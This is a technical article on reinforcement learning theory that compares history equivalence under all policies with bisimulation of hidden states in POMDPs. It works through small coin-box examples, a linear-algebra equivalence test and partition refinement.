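# When two environments count as the same for an agent: equivalence under all policies and bisimulation of hidden states

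## Histories, policies and hidden states

Two environments, or two models of one environment, are equivalent for an agent when the differences between them do not matter to the agent. This equivalence comes up in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and receiving observations and rewards, because such an agent rarely sees the full state of its surroundings. A robot, for example, may have a camera image but no list of where everything in the building is. Two environments can therefore have different hidden states and still look the same to the agent.

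Researchers use two main standards to decide whether two environments are the same for an agent. Under history equivalence, which considers only the actions and observations that pass between agent and environment, two environments are the same if every policy leads to the same probabilities of observations in both. Under bisimulation, they are the same if their hidden states can be matched step by step. The choice matters to anyone who wants to shrink a model without damaging it, or to give an agent a goal about things it cannot observe.

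### The exchange between agent and environment

At each step of an interaction, the agent chooses an action from a fixed list and the environment returns an observation. Any reward, a number that scores how well the agent is doing, is part of the observation. Armstrong (2018) adopts this convention in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* because his subject is the causal structure of environments, which doesn't require treating the reward separately.

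A history is the sequence of actions taken and observations received so far. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each next action after each history. Examples of policies are "press the left button until the light first flashes, then press the right one for ever" and "toss a coin at every step to choose a button". Some authors require a policy to name a single action after each history. Armstrong also allows policies that randomise, so policies that always name a single action are a special case.

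An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation, given the history and the agent's latest action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a work on learning among several agents, defines environments and policies as the same kind of mathematical object. A policy likewise gives the probability of each next action, given the history.

The usual notation comes from general reinforcement learning, the branch of the field that makes no assumption about how the environment works inside. Its central figure is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI entertains every environment whose probabilities a computer program can approximate from below, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the actions with the greatest expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, restate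 the set-up and write

ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

for the probability that environment ν produces the observations e₁ to eₜ when the agent takes the actions a₁ to aₜ. (They call e a "percept", meaning an observation together with any reward.) The double bar marks the actions as inputs. The environment assigns no probability to them, since choosing them is the policy's business. The expression breaks down into one factor per step:

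ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = ν(e₁ | a₁) × ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) × … × ν(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ)

Each factor is the probability of the next observation given everything before it, which is the rule in the definition above.

The notation is valid only under two conditions. The first is that an observation may depend on past and present actions but not on later ones. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) calls an environment with this property chronological. If two action sequences agree up to step t, the observations up to step t must have the same probabilities under both, even if the sequences differ afterwards.

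The other condition is that, for any history and any next action, the probabilities of the history extended by each possible observation sum to at most the probability of the history itself. For ordinary probabilities, the two are equal. Wyeth and Hutter allow the sum to be smaller because AIXI has to consider programs that may stop producing output, and no algorithm can filter out those programs in advance. The missing probability can be read as the chance that the interaction ends, or as a gap in what the model predicts. The comparison of the two standards does not depend on this shortfall, so ordinary probabilities are enough for it.

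A policy π and an environment ν together assign a probability to every history. To get this probability, we multiply the policy's probability for each action by the environment's probability for the observation that follows, then multiply the results across steps. If π presses the left button first with probability 3/4, and ν produces a flash after that press with probability 1/3, then the history "left, flash" has probability 1/4.

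*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) applies this definition of an environment both to the true environment, which the agent does not know, and to the agent's model of it. So one can ask whether two worlds count as the same, or two models, or a model and the world it is meant to describe.

### Hidden states and beliefs

So far the environment has no insides. Most people who build or study environments do give them insides, in the form of states.

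The simplest case is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, and the agent always sees the current one. The probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action, so the agent can ignore what happened earlier. Chess is roughly an MDP if the opponent has fixed habits that depend only on the position.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the environment moves between states as it does in an MDP, but the agent doesn't see the states. Instead, it receives an observation whose probabilities depend on the state. Armstrong specifies a POMDP by its states, actions and observations, a distribution over the starting state, a rule for moving between states, and a rule for how observations depend on the state. An MDP is the special case in which the observation is the state.

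Every POMDP yields an environment in the stateless sense. The probability of some observations given some actions is the sum, over every path the hidden states could have taken, of the probability that the states followed that path and produced those observations. The result is a function ν of actions and observations alone, and many POMDPs can yield the same ν. Renaming a POMDP's states or adding a state that can never be reached leaves ν unchanged, and nobody would call the result a new environment. The disputed cases are those in which POMDPs with the same ν have hidden states that differ in other ways.

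An agent that knows the POMDP can still work out how likely it is to be in each hidden state, given its history. This probability distribution is its belief state. It does not depend on the policy that produced the history, because a policy reacts only to histories. The policy therefore contributes the same factor to the probability of every hidden path that fits the history, and this factor cancels in Bayes's rule.

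After each step the agent can compute the new belief from the old one without going back over the whole history. Castro, Panangaden and Precup, in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give the rule as follows, where b is the old belief, a the action, o the observation and b′ the new belief:

b′(s′) = Pr(o | s′, a) × Σₛ Pr(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

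The sum is the predicted probability of each state s′ after the action. The factor in front weights this probability by how likely the observation is in that state, and the division makes the results add up to 1.

For example, a pump may be either sound or worn, and its operator can run it and listen for an alarm but cannot look inside. The operator initially assigns probability 0.8 to sound and 0.2 to worn. Each run turns a sound pump into a worn one with probability 1/4, and a worn pump stays worn. After each run, the alarm rings with probability 0.9 if the pump is worn and 0.1 if it is sound.

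Before listening for the alarm, the operator predicts that the pump is sound with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 and worn with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. When the alarm rings, the operator multiplies each prediction by the probability of an alarm in that state, which gives weights of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for sound and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for worn. These total 0.42, so the new belief is 0.06/0.42 = 1/7 for sound and 6/7 for worn. If the alarm had stayed silent, the weights would have been 0.54 and 0.04, and the belief that the pump is worn would have dropped to about 0.07.

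Once the starting belief is fixed, each history leads to one belief state. Many standard methods therefore replace the POMDP with an MDP whose states are the beliefs, which the agent can always work out.

### Where the two standards come from

In the AIXI tradition, an environment is the function ν, so two descriptions that give the same observation probabilities after every history and action describe one mathematical object. History equivalence needs to be stated as a separate relation only if one starts from hidden states. Armstrong does this for POMDPs, calling two of them equivalent if an agent placed in one could never work out which of the two it was in. The formal test is an equation that must hold for all policies. Computer scientists already had a related idea called trace equivalence, which Castro and colleagues credit to Tony Hoare's 1980 work on communicating processes.

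Bisimulation comes from the same area of computer science and the same year. Robin Milner wanted a theory of machines that interact with one another, which he thought existing automata theory had failed to provide. For such machines, a list of the sequences a machine can produce may leave out something a user cares about. A standard example compares two vending machines. After a customer inserts a coin, the tea and coffee buttons both work on the first machine. The second machine selects a drink as the coin drops, and only the button for that drink works. Both machines can produce the same complete sequences, "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee", but a customer who wants tea can get stuck at the second.

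The vending machine illustration does not apply directly to reinforcement learning, where the agent can always take any action. Pressing a dead button produces an observation ("nothing happened"), so the two machines already differ in their histories. It is harder to say whether bisimulation still adds anything to comparing histories once the agent can observe refusals.

Milner's 1980 definition built up equivalence between processes by depth. All processes are equivalent at depth 0. Two processes are equivalent at depth n + 1 if each can match every move of the other with a move of the same kind, leading to processes that are equivalent at depth n. They are fully equivalent if they are equivalent at every finite depth. Jeffrey (2011), in *Robin Milner, 1934-2010*, quotes Milner's account of how David Park, a houseguest who was reading the book, announced at breakfast that something was wrong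 with it: "this isn't a maximal fixed point."

Park's objection applies when a process has infinitely many options. Suppose one process can choose to run for any finite number of steps, and another has the same options plus that of running for ever. The two pass Milner's test because, at any given depth, the first process can imitate the endless run by picking a long enough finite one, even though any run it picks will eventually stop. Park's definition drops the depths and requires a single matching of states that still holds after every move. Any such matching is a bisimulation. The two definitions agree for processes with finitely many options at each point, so the problem does not arise in finite environments. The lasting benefit of Park's definition was a way to prove two states equivalent by exhibiting a matching and checking it one step at a time.

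Jeffrey finds the idea of bisimulation implicit in Edward Moore's 1956 procedure for shrinking automata. Sangiorgi (2011), in *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction*, records that researchers in modal logic and set theory arrived at the idea at roughly the same time as computer scientists.

Milner's processes had possible moves but no probabilities for them. Larsen and Skou (1989) extended bisimulation to probabilistic processes in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing*. In their version, matched states must have the same total probability of moving into each group of matched states, but their probabilities of moving to individual states within a group may differ.

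Planning researchers then took up bisimulation because MDPs are often too large to solve, and merging states that behave alike gives a smaller problem. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, adapted known algorithms for minimising automata to produce a reduced MDP whose solution also solves the original. In 2003, Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig compared several notions of equivalence between states. According to *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004), Givan, Dean and Greig settled on bisimulation as the most suitable, with the added requirement that matched states give equal rewards.

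History equivalence was developed by theorists who had no states to compare. Bisimulation came to reinforcement learning through people who had a full list of states and wanted a shorter one, in problems where the agent could see the states too. When Castro and colleagues compared the two standards in 2009, they found comparatively little earlier work on bisimulation for POMDPs, where the states are hidden and both standards apply to the same object.

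### The early-coin box and the late-coin box

Two very small environments are enough to compare the standards. Each is a box with two buttons, L and R, and a display that shows a blank, a 0 or a 1.

In both boxes, the first press has no effect and the display stays blank. The early-coin box flips a hidden coin during this first step. On the second press, it shows 1 if the button matches the coin (L with heads, R with tails) and 0 otherwise. The late-coin box flips its coin only after the second press, and shows 1 or 0 with probability 1/2 each, whichever button the agent chose. After that, both boxes show only blanks.

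| Box | State | Button | Display | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-coin | start | L or R | blank | heads or tails, probability 1/2 each |
| Early-coin | heads | L | 1 | end |
| Early-coin | heads | R | 0 | end |
| Early-coin | tails | L | 0 | end |
| Early-coin | tails | R | 1 | end |
| Early-coin | end | L or R | blank | end |
| Late-coin | start | L or R | blank | middle |
| Late-coin | middle | L or R | 1 or 0, probability 1/2 each | end |
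| Late-coin | end | L or R | blank | end |

In the table, each display belongs to a move between states. Under Armstrong's convention, the observation depends only on the state just entered, so one would have to split "end" into a state that shows 1, a state that shows 0 and a blank state that follows either. The histories and their probabilities would be the same.

The early-coin box has four states and the late-coin box has three. After one press, an agent that knows it has the early-coin box assigns probability 1/2 each to the states "heads" and "tails", while an agent that knows it has the late-coin box is certain that the state is "middle". After the next press, both are certain that the state is "end", though the first agent can also use its button and the display to work out how the coin landed.

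Two closed boxes each contain a coin. After the first button press, the coin in one box has already landed heads or tails, while the coin in the other has not yet been flipped. The agent cannot see inside either box. It can only press two buttons and read a display, but it may choose its presses according to any policy. The question is whether the boxes are two environments or one environment described in two ways.

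## Testing whether two environments agree under every policy

Two environments are history equivalent if every policy produces every history with the same probability in both. If the environments have finitely many hidden states, a short calculation can determine whether they are equivalent, because it only needs to compare policies that do not react to what they observe. Running every policy would be impossible, since there are infinitely many and most do react to what they observe.

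### The definition, and histories that cannot happen

Armstrong starts with two environments that have the same actions and observations, so that a policy for one is also a policy for the other. He calls them m-equivalent if

μ(h′ | h, π) = μ*(h′ | h, π)

for every policy π and all histories h and h′ of at most m steps. Here μ and μ* are the two environments, and each side is the probability that an interaction that began with h goes on to h′ when the agent follows π. The environments are equivalent if the equation holds for every m.

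When h is the empty history, the equation compares the probabilities of h′ itself. These comparisons are enough, because the probability of continuing from h to h′ is the probability of h′ divided by the probability of h.

The division fails if h has probability zero. Sometimes this is only because of the policy. If an agent never presses R, for example, every history containing R has probability zero. This isn't a problem, because the definition covers all policies, including those that press R. But some histories have probability zero under every policy. In the coin boxes, for example, no policy leads to a 1 on the first press. We could make up different rules for what the early-coin and late-coin boxes would do after a 1 on the first press, but history equivalence would ignore these rules because they wouldn't change the probability of any history.

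Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, exclude histories that are impossible in both models for the same reason. Nobody can observe such a history, so it cannot be evidence for either model. A history that is impossible in only one model does count as a difference, because an agent that observes it can rule that model out.

### Why fixed action sequences are enough

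The probability of a history splits into a part that depends only on the environment and a part that depends only on the policy. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use this fact in the following form, given here in the double-bar notation:

P(h | π, ν) = ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) × π(a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁e₁) × … × π(aₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁)

The proof regroups the factors in a history's probability. Each step contributes one factor from the policy and one from the environment, so the probability is the product of all the policy's factors times the product of all the environment's factors. The environment's product is ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ). In a POMDP, the policy's factors are the same for every path through the hidden states, so they can be factored out of the sum over paths.

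A fixed action sequence is a policy that takes the sequence's k-th action at step k, whatever it has observed. For a history containing those actions, all the policy's factors are 1, so the probability of the history is ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

Now suppose that some policy, which may react to observations and randomise its actions, gives a history h different probabilities in ν and ν′. The policy's factor is the same in both probabilities, and it cannot be zero, or both probabilities would be zero. The environments' factors must therefore differ, so an agent that takes the actions in h in order, whatever it observes, also gives h different probabilities in the two environments. Environments that agree for every fixed action sequence therefore agree for every policy.

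Suppose a policy presses L, then presses R if a light flashes and L if it does not. If this policy separates two environments, some history, such as "L, flash, R, dark", has a different probability in each. The fixed sequence L, R then separates them too. An agent that reacts to observations may need fewer trials, but it cannot detect a difference that every fixed sequence would miss.

Castro and colleagues defined their version of the relation over fixed action sequences and conjectured that a very similar analysis would work for policies that react. The factorisation shows that both kinds of policy give the same relation, as long as the policy reacts only to what the trajectory records and the environment responds to the agent's actions, not to the policy behind them. The result therefore fails for an environment that can read or predict the policy.

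*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that the double-bar expression is not an ordinary conditional probability. Estimating it from records as if it were one can give the wrong value. Suppose an agent presses L twice on the late-coin box, then presses L again if the display showed 1 and R if it showed 0. The display showed 1 in every record with three presses of L, but the environment's probability of showing 1 is still 1/2. The third press is evidence about the display only because the policy made it depend on the display. Dividing the frequency of each history by the policy's part of its probability removes this distortion.

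### A test for finite POMDPs

Even fixed action sequences are infinite in number. For POMDPs with finitely many states, linear algebra reduces the comparison to a few of them.

For each action a and observation e, write a matrix T(e | a) with one row and one column per hidden state. The entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that an environment in state s, given action a, shows e and moves to s′. Then

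ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = p × T(e₁ | a₁) × … × T(eₜ | aₜ) × **1**

where p is the row of starting probabilities and **1** is a column of ones, which adds up the probabilities of ending in each state. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, use the same formula to design simulated worlds for testing AI agents. They call ν the agent's interface with the world. A small simulation with the same interface as a large one is as good for the purpose, since no agent could tell them apart, however capable it was.

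Leaving out p gives a vector whose entry for each hidden state is the probability of these observations, given these actions, if the environment starts in that state. For two models with n₁ and n₂ states, we join their vectors end to end, so each history has one joint vector with n₁ + n₂ entries. The test then runs as follows.

1. Start a list with the joint vector of the empty history, which consists of ones.
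2. Take a vector from the list and place one more action and observation at the front of its history, by multiplying each model's part by that model's matrix for the pair.
3. If the result is not a weighted sum of vectors already on the list (negative weights are allowed), add it to the list along with its history.
4. Continue until no action-observation pair gives anything new for any vector on the list.
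5. For each vector on the list, average the first model's entries using its starting probabilities, and do the same for the second model. The models are history equivalent if the two averages match for every vector.

The procedure must stop, because a list of vectors with n₁ + n₂ entries, none of them a weighted sum of the others, can have at most n₁ + n₂ members. When it stops, extending any listed vector gives a weighted sum of listed vectors. Extending that sum gives another, so every history's vector is a weighted sum of listed vectors. If the models agree on the listed vectors, they therefore agree on every history. If they disagree on a listed vector, the actions in its history are an experiment that separates the models.

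Kiefer (2020), in *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata*, proves the result in the opposite direction, working forwards from the starting probabilities. If two models differ, some history of at most n₁ + n₂ − 1 steps distinguishes them. The number of arithmetic operations grows with the cube of n₁ + n₂, multiplied by the number of action-observation pairs. Kiefer traces the idea to a 1961 paper by Marcel-Paul Schützenberger. Textbooks of the 1970s still described a search through all sequences up to the length bound, which takes exponential time. Tzeng published an explicit polynomial-time algorithm in 1992. *On the Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for Q-weighted Automata* (2013) adds a randomised method, which encodes all sequences up to the bound in a single polynomial and evaluates it at random numbers.

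For the two coin boxes, the list stops at four vectors, though the bound would allow seven:

| History | Early: start | Early: heads | Early: tails | Early: end | Late: start | Late: middle | Late: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L, blank | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| L, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| L, blank, L, blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

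Every other history gives a weighted sum of these rows. For example, the vector for "L, 0" is the first row minus the second and third. Both boxes always begin in their "start" state, so the last step of the test compares the two "start" columns, which are identical. The boxes are therefore history equivalent. Whatever the agent presses, the second display is 1 with probability 1/2, and no policy can exploit the difference in when the coin lands.

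If the coin in the early-coin box is instead biased to land heads with probability 0.6, the vector for the history "L, blank, L, 1" has an entry of 0.6 for the early box's start and 0.5 for the late box's start. Every weighted sum of the four rows has equal entries in those two places, so the new vector joins the list and the comparison fails. The action sequence L, L distinguishes the boxes because it produces a 1 with probability 0.6 in the early box and 0.5 in the late box.

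Suppose the late-coin box also has a biased coin and shows 1 with probability 0.6, whichever button the agent chose. The sequence L, L no longer separates the boxes, but L, R does, because after L, R the early-coin box shows 1 with probability 0.4 and the late-coin box with probability 0.6. An agent that only presses L would never detect this difference.

The test is tractable partly because it runs the same policy in both environments. In *Trace Refinement in Labelled Markov Decision Processes*, Fijalkow, Kiefer and Shirmohammadi (2015) studied a looser question, in which an observer sees a system's outputs but not its controller's choices. They asked whether, for every strategy in one system, some strategy in the other gives the same output probabilities. No algorithm can answer this in general, even when the controller of the first system has no choices.

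### What an agent can learn from data

The matrix test needs both models written out in full. An agent usually has only records of what happened, and these support weaker conclusions.

Two machines might behave identically for a thousand presses and differ on the next, so no finite experiment can establish full equivalence without a limit on the number of hidden states. By Kiefer's bound, two models that first differ at step 1,001 must have at least 1,002 states between them. If they have fewer, agreement over the first thousand steps implies agreement forever.

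A difference within the first m steps may lie in a branch that the agent rarely enters. If the environment's randomness leads there once in a million runs, the agent needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing the branch at least once. A branch can also be rare because of the agent's own behaviour. Murjani and Patel built pairs of models that differ only if the agent walks down a corridor and takes a particular action at the far end. An agent that chooses at random between two actions completes a given sequence of d steps with probability about 2⁻ᵈ. For d = 8, five random runs typically multiplied the odds in favour of the true model by about 1.15, while five runs of the right sequence multiplied them by about 1,000.

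If the agent's policy never enters the branch, more data does not help. Murjani and Patel call two models equivalent relative to a policy if they give the same probability to every history that the policy can generate. They prove that no amount of data collected under that policy changes the odds between the models.

Their example is a maze in which an agent can wait or run. In one model, the first observation is a cue, left or right, and running later reveals the cue again. In the other, every observation is a fair coin flip. An agent that always waits sees fair coin flips in both models. In the first model, it has probability 1/2 of reaching each of the two states that store a cue, so visiting every state is not enough to identify a model. The history "wait, left, run, right" has probability 0 in the first model and 1/4 in the second, but an agent that never runs cannot observe this difference.

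Murjani and Patel also give an algorithm that looks for the missing experiment. It applies to models whose hidden state is determined by the history, and to policies that always choose from the same set of actions. Starting from the two initial states, it visits every pair of states that the policy can reach in both models together and checks whether any action in the policy's set has different observation probabilities in the two models. If none does, data from the policy will never distinguish the models. An earlier guarantee for learning from recorded data assumed that the recording policy could tell certain states apart. Murjani and Patel computed the quantity this assumption depends on for four small test environments and found that it was exactly zero in three.

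Two estimates of the same probability almost never match exactly, so Murjani and Patel's test accepts small mismatches. With a suitable tolerance, the test is correct once the estimation error is below a quarter of the smallest true difference between the models. Someone with only the data does not know how small that difference might be, so they can show that two environments differ by more than a given amount but not that they are exactly the same.

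All of this assumes the agent can start again. An agent with a single biased early-coin box sees one informative display and then only blanks. If it presses L and sees a 1, the odds that the box is the biased one rather than the fair late-coin box are multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. If it sees a 0, they are multiplied by 0.8. The agent would need about 150 fresh boxes, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1. Armstrong's informal gloss is that an agent could never work out which of two equivalent environments it is in. Without restarts, this is also true of some environments that are not equivalent.

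Traps make this worse, since trying one action can remove the chance to try another. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an action ends the interaction half the time. Suppose an agent is unsure whether it faces this environment or a safe one that is otherwise identical. Each time it takes the action and the interaction continues, its odds on the dangerous environment halve. If the interaction ends, that confirms the danger, but the agent has no steps left in which to use the knowledge. History equivalence still counts the two environments as different, because it compares the probabilities of whole histories, each starting from a fresh environment.

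### A mixture of environments is one environment

An agent that does not know its environment can assign a prior weight w(ν) to each candidate ν and predict with the weighted average:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σᵥ w(ν) × ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

This average is itself an environment. Adding up each candidate's probabilities over the latest observation gives its probability for the shorter history. The same is true of the average, and later actions still have no effect on earlier observations. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* relies on this fact to run a planning algorithm written for one environment on a mixture of many. The mixture predicts the next observation by averaging the candidates' predictions, weighting each candidate by its probability given the history so far.

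For a simple case based on the coin boxes, take two boxes with no coin in them. On the second press, one shows 1 for L and 0 for R, and the other does the reverse. If an agent thinks the two are equally likely, its mixture of them gives every history the same probability as the early-coin box does, and so the same as the late-coin box. History equivalence therefore does not distinguish uncertainty about which of two predictable boxes the agent has from uncertainty about a chance outcome in a box it knows completely, such as the late-coin box.

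Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who may ask one parent, once, whether to become a banker or a doctor. Under one prior, the parents always agree, and both answers are equally likely. Under another, each parent's answer is an independent coin flip. Whichever parent the child asks, each answer has probability 1/2 under both priors, so they define the same environment. The priors differ only in what the other parent would have said, which can still matter to an agent whose goal refers to it.

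The equivalence depends on how long the interaction lasts. Suppose the boxes started again after the second press instead of going blank. An unknown but predictable box that shows 1 for L in the first round will show 1 for L in every round, while the late-coin box flips a new coin each round. If an agent keeps pressing L, the probability that it sees a 1 in the first round and a 0 in the second is 0 in the mixture and 1/4 in the late-coin box. The two environments therefore first differ at the fourth step.

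Even when a mixture is treated as one environment, an agent can lose reward by not knowing which candidate it is in. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that a fixed policy's expected reward in a mixture is the weighted average of its expected rewards in the candidates. However, the best achievable expected reward in the mixture can be lower than the weighted average of the best achievable in each candidate. For example, if a display of 1 is worth one point, an agent that knows which predictable box it has can always earn the point, but an agent facing the mixture can expect only half a point, whatever it does.

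### When probabilities sum to less than one

AIXI's hypotheses include environments whose probabilities for the next observation add up to less than one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines this class separately from the class of computable environments with ordinary probabilities. History equivalence also applies to the larger class, where two environments are equivalent if their values of ν match for every sequence of actions and observations. The factorisation still holds because it only rearranges a product, so fixed action sequences are still enough to test equivalence. The matrix test also works because Kiefer's proof allows any numbers in the matrices.

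With ordinary probabilities, agreement on all histories of exactly m steps guarantees agreement on shorter ones, because adding up the probabilities of the longer histories gives those of the shorter. This fails when some probability is missing, so each length needs its own comparison. Suppose only one observation is possible. One environment always produces it at the first step, then stops half the time before the second. Another stops half the time before the first step and otherwise completes both steps. Both give the two-step history probability 1/2, but the first gives the one-step history probability 1 and the second gives it 1/2.

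If the missing probability is the chance that the interaction ends, one can restore ordinary probabilities by counting finished histories as outcomes. Wyeth and Hutter prove there is exactly one way to do this. The probability of ending after a given history is the probability of that history minus the total probability of its one-step extensions. Two environments are then equivalent exactly when they agree on the probabilities of these endings and of what the agent observes.

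If the shortfall is instead read as a gap in what the model predicts, Wyeth and Hutter take ν to represent the set of all probability distributions that give each event at least the probability ν gives it. Equivalent environments produce the same set, so they remain interchangeable, although the value an agent assigns to a policy can depend on which of the two readings it uses.

Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to one, a common repair, can make different environments look the same. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and never ends the interaction, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but half the time ends the interaction before the agent receives it. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ, so always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. Rescaling removes the chance of ending, so the environment becomes identical to one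 in which action 2 never ends the interaction. Always taking action 2 then appears to be worth 2, and an agent that planned with the rescaled model would choose action 2, which is worse in the original environment.

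## Testing whether hidden states are bisimilar

The early-coin box and the late-coin box are history equivalent but not bisimilar. Bisimulation compares individual hidden states, and no single state of the early-coin box behaves like the late-coin box's "middle" state.

### The definition

In an MDP the agent sees the states, so only rewards and moves need comparing. Castro and colleagues start from a way of sorting the states into groups, with each state in exactly one group. The sorting is a bisimulation if any two states in the same group meet two conditions for every action:

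- They give each reward with the same probability.
- They have the same total probability of moving into each group.

Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same group. The conditions compare whole distributions of rewards, not just averages, so a state that always gives a reward of 1 is not bisimilar to one that gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability.

To apply the definition, one proposes a grouping of the states and then checks it, so the definition is not circular even though its conditions refer to the groups themselves. Giving each state its own group always passes the check, as *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out, but this merges no states. The bisimulation of interest is the largest one, which groups two states together whenever any bisimulation does and so has the fewest groups.

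In a POMDP, observations take the place of rewards. Write T(e | a)[s, s′] for the entry in row s and column s′ of the matrix from the history test. States s and t may share a group only if, for every action a, observation e and group C,

Σ T(e | a)[s, s′] = Σ T(e | a)[t, s′], with both sums over the states s′ in C.

Each side is the probability of showing e and moving into C. Summing over all groups gives the probability of showing e, and summing over all observations gives the probability of moving into C, so the equation ensures that both probabilities match.

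To compare two environments, we put all their states in one list, with no moves from one environment to the other, and check whether the two starting states are bisimilar. If the starting states are chosen at random, each group of bisimilar states must have the same total starting probability in both environments.

This works for finitely many states, but Moroni and Sánchez Terraf (2024), in *A classification of bisimilarities for general Markov decision processes*, warn that on some continuous state spaces the answer can depend on what else is in the list. Even without a second environment, it can depend on which sets of states the model assigns probabilities to. In one of their examples, two states each jump to a random point between 0 and 1. The probability of landing in any given interval is the same from both states, but the probability of landing in one particular set, too irregular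 to have a length, is different. The two states are bisimilar only if the model doesn't assign a probability to that set.

### Splitting states into groups

Partition refinement starts with groups that are too large and splits them until the condition holds, so there is no need to try every possible sorting. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, in *Policy-contingent abstraction for robust robot control*, took the method from Dean and Givan and extended it to POMDPs. With rewards counted as part of the observation, the method works as follows.

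1. Put two states in the same group if they give every observation with the same probability after every action.
2. Within each group, compare the states' probabilities of showing each observation and moving into each current group, for every action.
3. If some of these probabilities differ, split the group so that only states with equal probabilities stay together. Then repeat step 2 with the new groups.
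4. Stop when no group splits.

The two coin boxes have seven states in total. The four start and end states show a blank whichever button the agent presses, so step 1 puts them in one group. It puts each of the other three in its own group, because when the agent presses L, "heads" shows 1, "tails" shows 0, and "middle" shows 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each.

| Stage | Groups |
|---|---|
| After step 1 | {early start, late start, early end, late end}, {heads}, {tails}, {middle} |
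| After the first split | {early start}, {late start}, {early end, late end}, {heads}, {tails}, {middle} |
| After another comparison | no change |

The first comparison splits the large group because the early start moves to "heads" or "tails" with probability 1/2 each, the late start always moves to "middle", and the end states stay where they are. The two end states remain together because nothing distinguishes them. The two start states are in different groups, so the boxes are not bisimilar.

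In the table of the history test, the entries for "middle" were the averages of the entries for "heads" and "tails". An even mixture of "heads" and "tails" therefore behaves exactly like "middle". Bisimulation of hidden states cannot use this fact, because it matches one state with another and never with a mixture. (Applied to belief states, which are such mixtures, it can.)

Refinement never separates two bisimilar states. Step 1 keeps them together because they give the same observations. As long as no earlier split has separated a bisimilar pair, each current group is a union of groups from the largest bisimulation. Bisimilar states have equal probabilities of moving into each group in the union, and therefore into the union, so the next comparison keeps them together. The final sorting also meets the bisimulation condition, so it is the largest bisimulation.

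Each round except the last creates at least one new group, so n states need at most n rounds. In *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, Even-Dar and Mansour give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether two MDPs are equivalent. They also prove that it is NP-hard to find the smallest MDP that is approximately equivalent to a given one, so no fast general method is known.

Refinement keeps states together if they differ only in what they record about the past. Suppose a new version of the late-coin box records which button the agent pressed first, so it has a "middle after L" and a "middle after R", but still flips a fair coin at the second press. These two states have the same observation probabilities as the original "middle" and also move to "end", so all three stay in one group. The new box's start state is therefore bisimilar to the original's, even though the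 new box has an extra state.

By contrast, merging bisimilar states cannot shrink the early-coin box, because its four states all end up in different groups. Yet the late-coin box produces the same histories with three states. Rosas and colleagues point out that merging bisimilar states usually does not produce the smallest model with a given interface, and they know of no general algorithm that does.

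Exact matches can also be rare in a large problem. Pineau and colleagues needed a controller for Pearl, a robot that reminded nursing-home residents of appointments and guided them down corridors. They divided its job into subtasks with a few actions each and applied refinement within each subtask, where many details don't matter. For example, the robot's position is unlikely to change while it is answering a question about the weather. Their planner found a policy for the 576-state problem in 18 minutes, while an exact POMDP solver completed two iterations in 24 hours. Most of the speedup came from dividing the job into subtasks and merging states within them, and some came from using an approximate solver for the top-level task.

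### Bisimilar states produce the same histories

If two environments have bisimilar starting states, they are history equivalent, but the coin boxes show that the converse is false.

Let P(s) be the probability of observing e₁…eₜ when the agent takes actions a₁…aₜ and the environment starts in state s. We prove by induction on t that P(s) = P(s′) whenever s and s′ are bisimilar. For t = 0, both probabilities are 1.

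Now suppose the claim holds for sequences of t − 1 steps. After the first step, the environment is in some state s′ and still has to produce e₂…eₜ in response to a₂…aₜ. By assumption, all the states in a group C do this with the same probability, which we can call q(C). So

P(s) = Σ (probability that s, given a₁, shows e₁ and moves into C) × q(C),

with the sum over all groups C. Bisimilar states have the same probability of showing e₁ and moving into C, and q(C) does not depend on where the environment started. The sum is therefore the same for t, which proves the claim. Since fixed action sequences are enough to test history equivalence, the two environments agree under every policy.

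If the starting states are random, we average P over the groups. Equal starting probabilities for each group then give equal averages.

### When trajectories name the states

The proof assumes that histories and bisimulation use the same observations. Castro and colleagues examine MDPs in which the observations differ. They call two states trajectory equivalent if, for every fixed action sequence, each trajectory has the same probability from both states. In their first definition, a trajectory lists each reward and the exact state that follows it.

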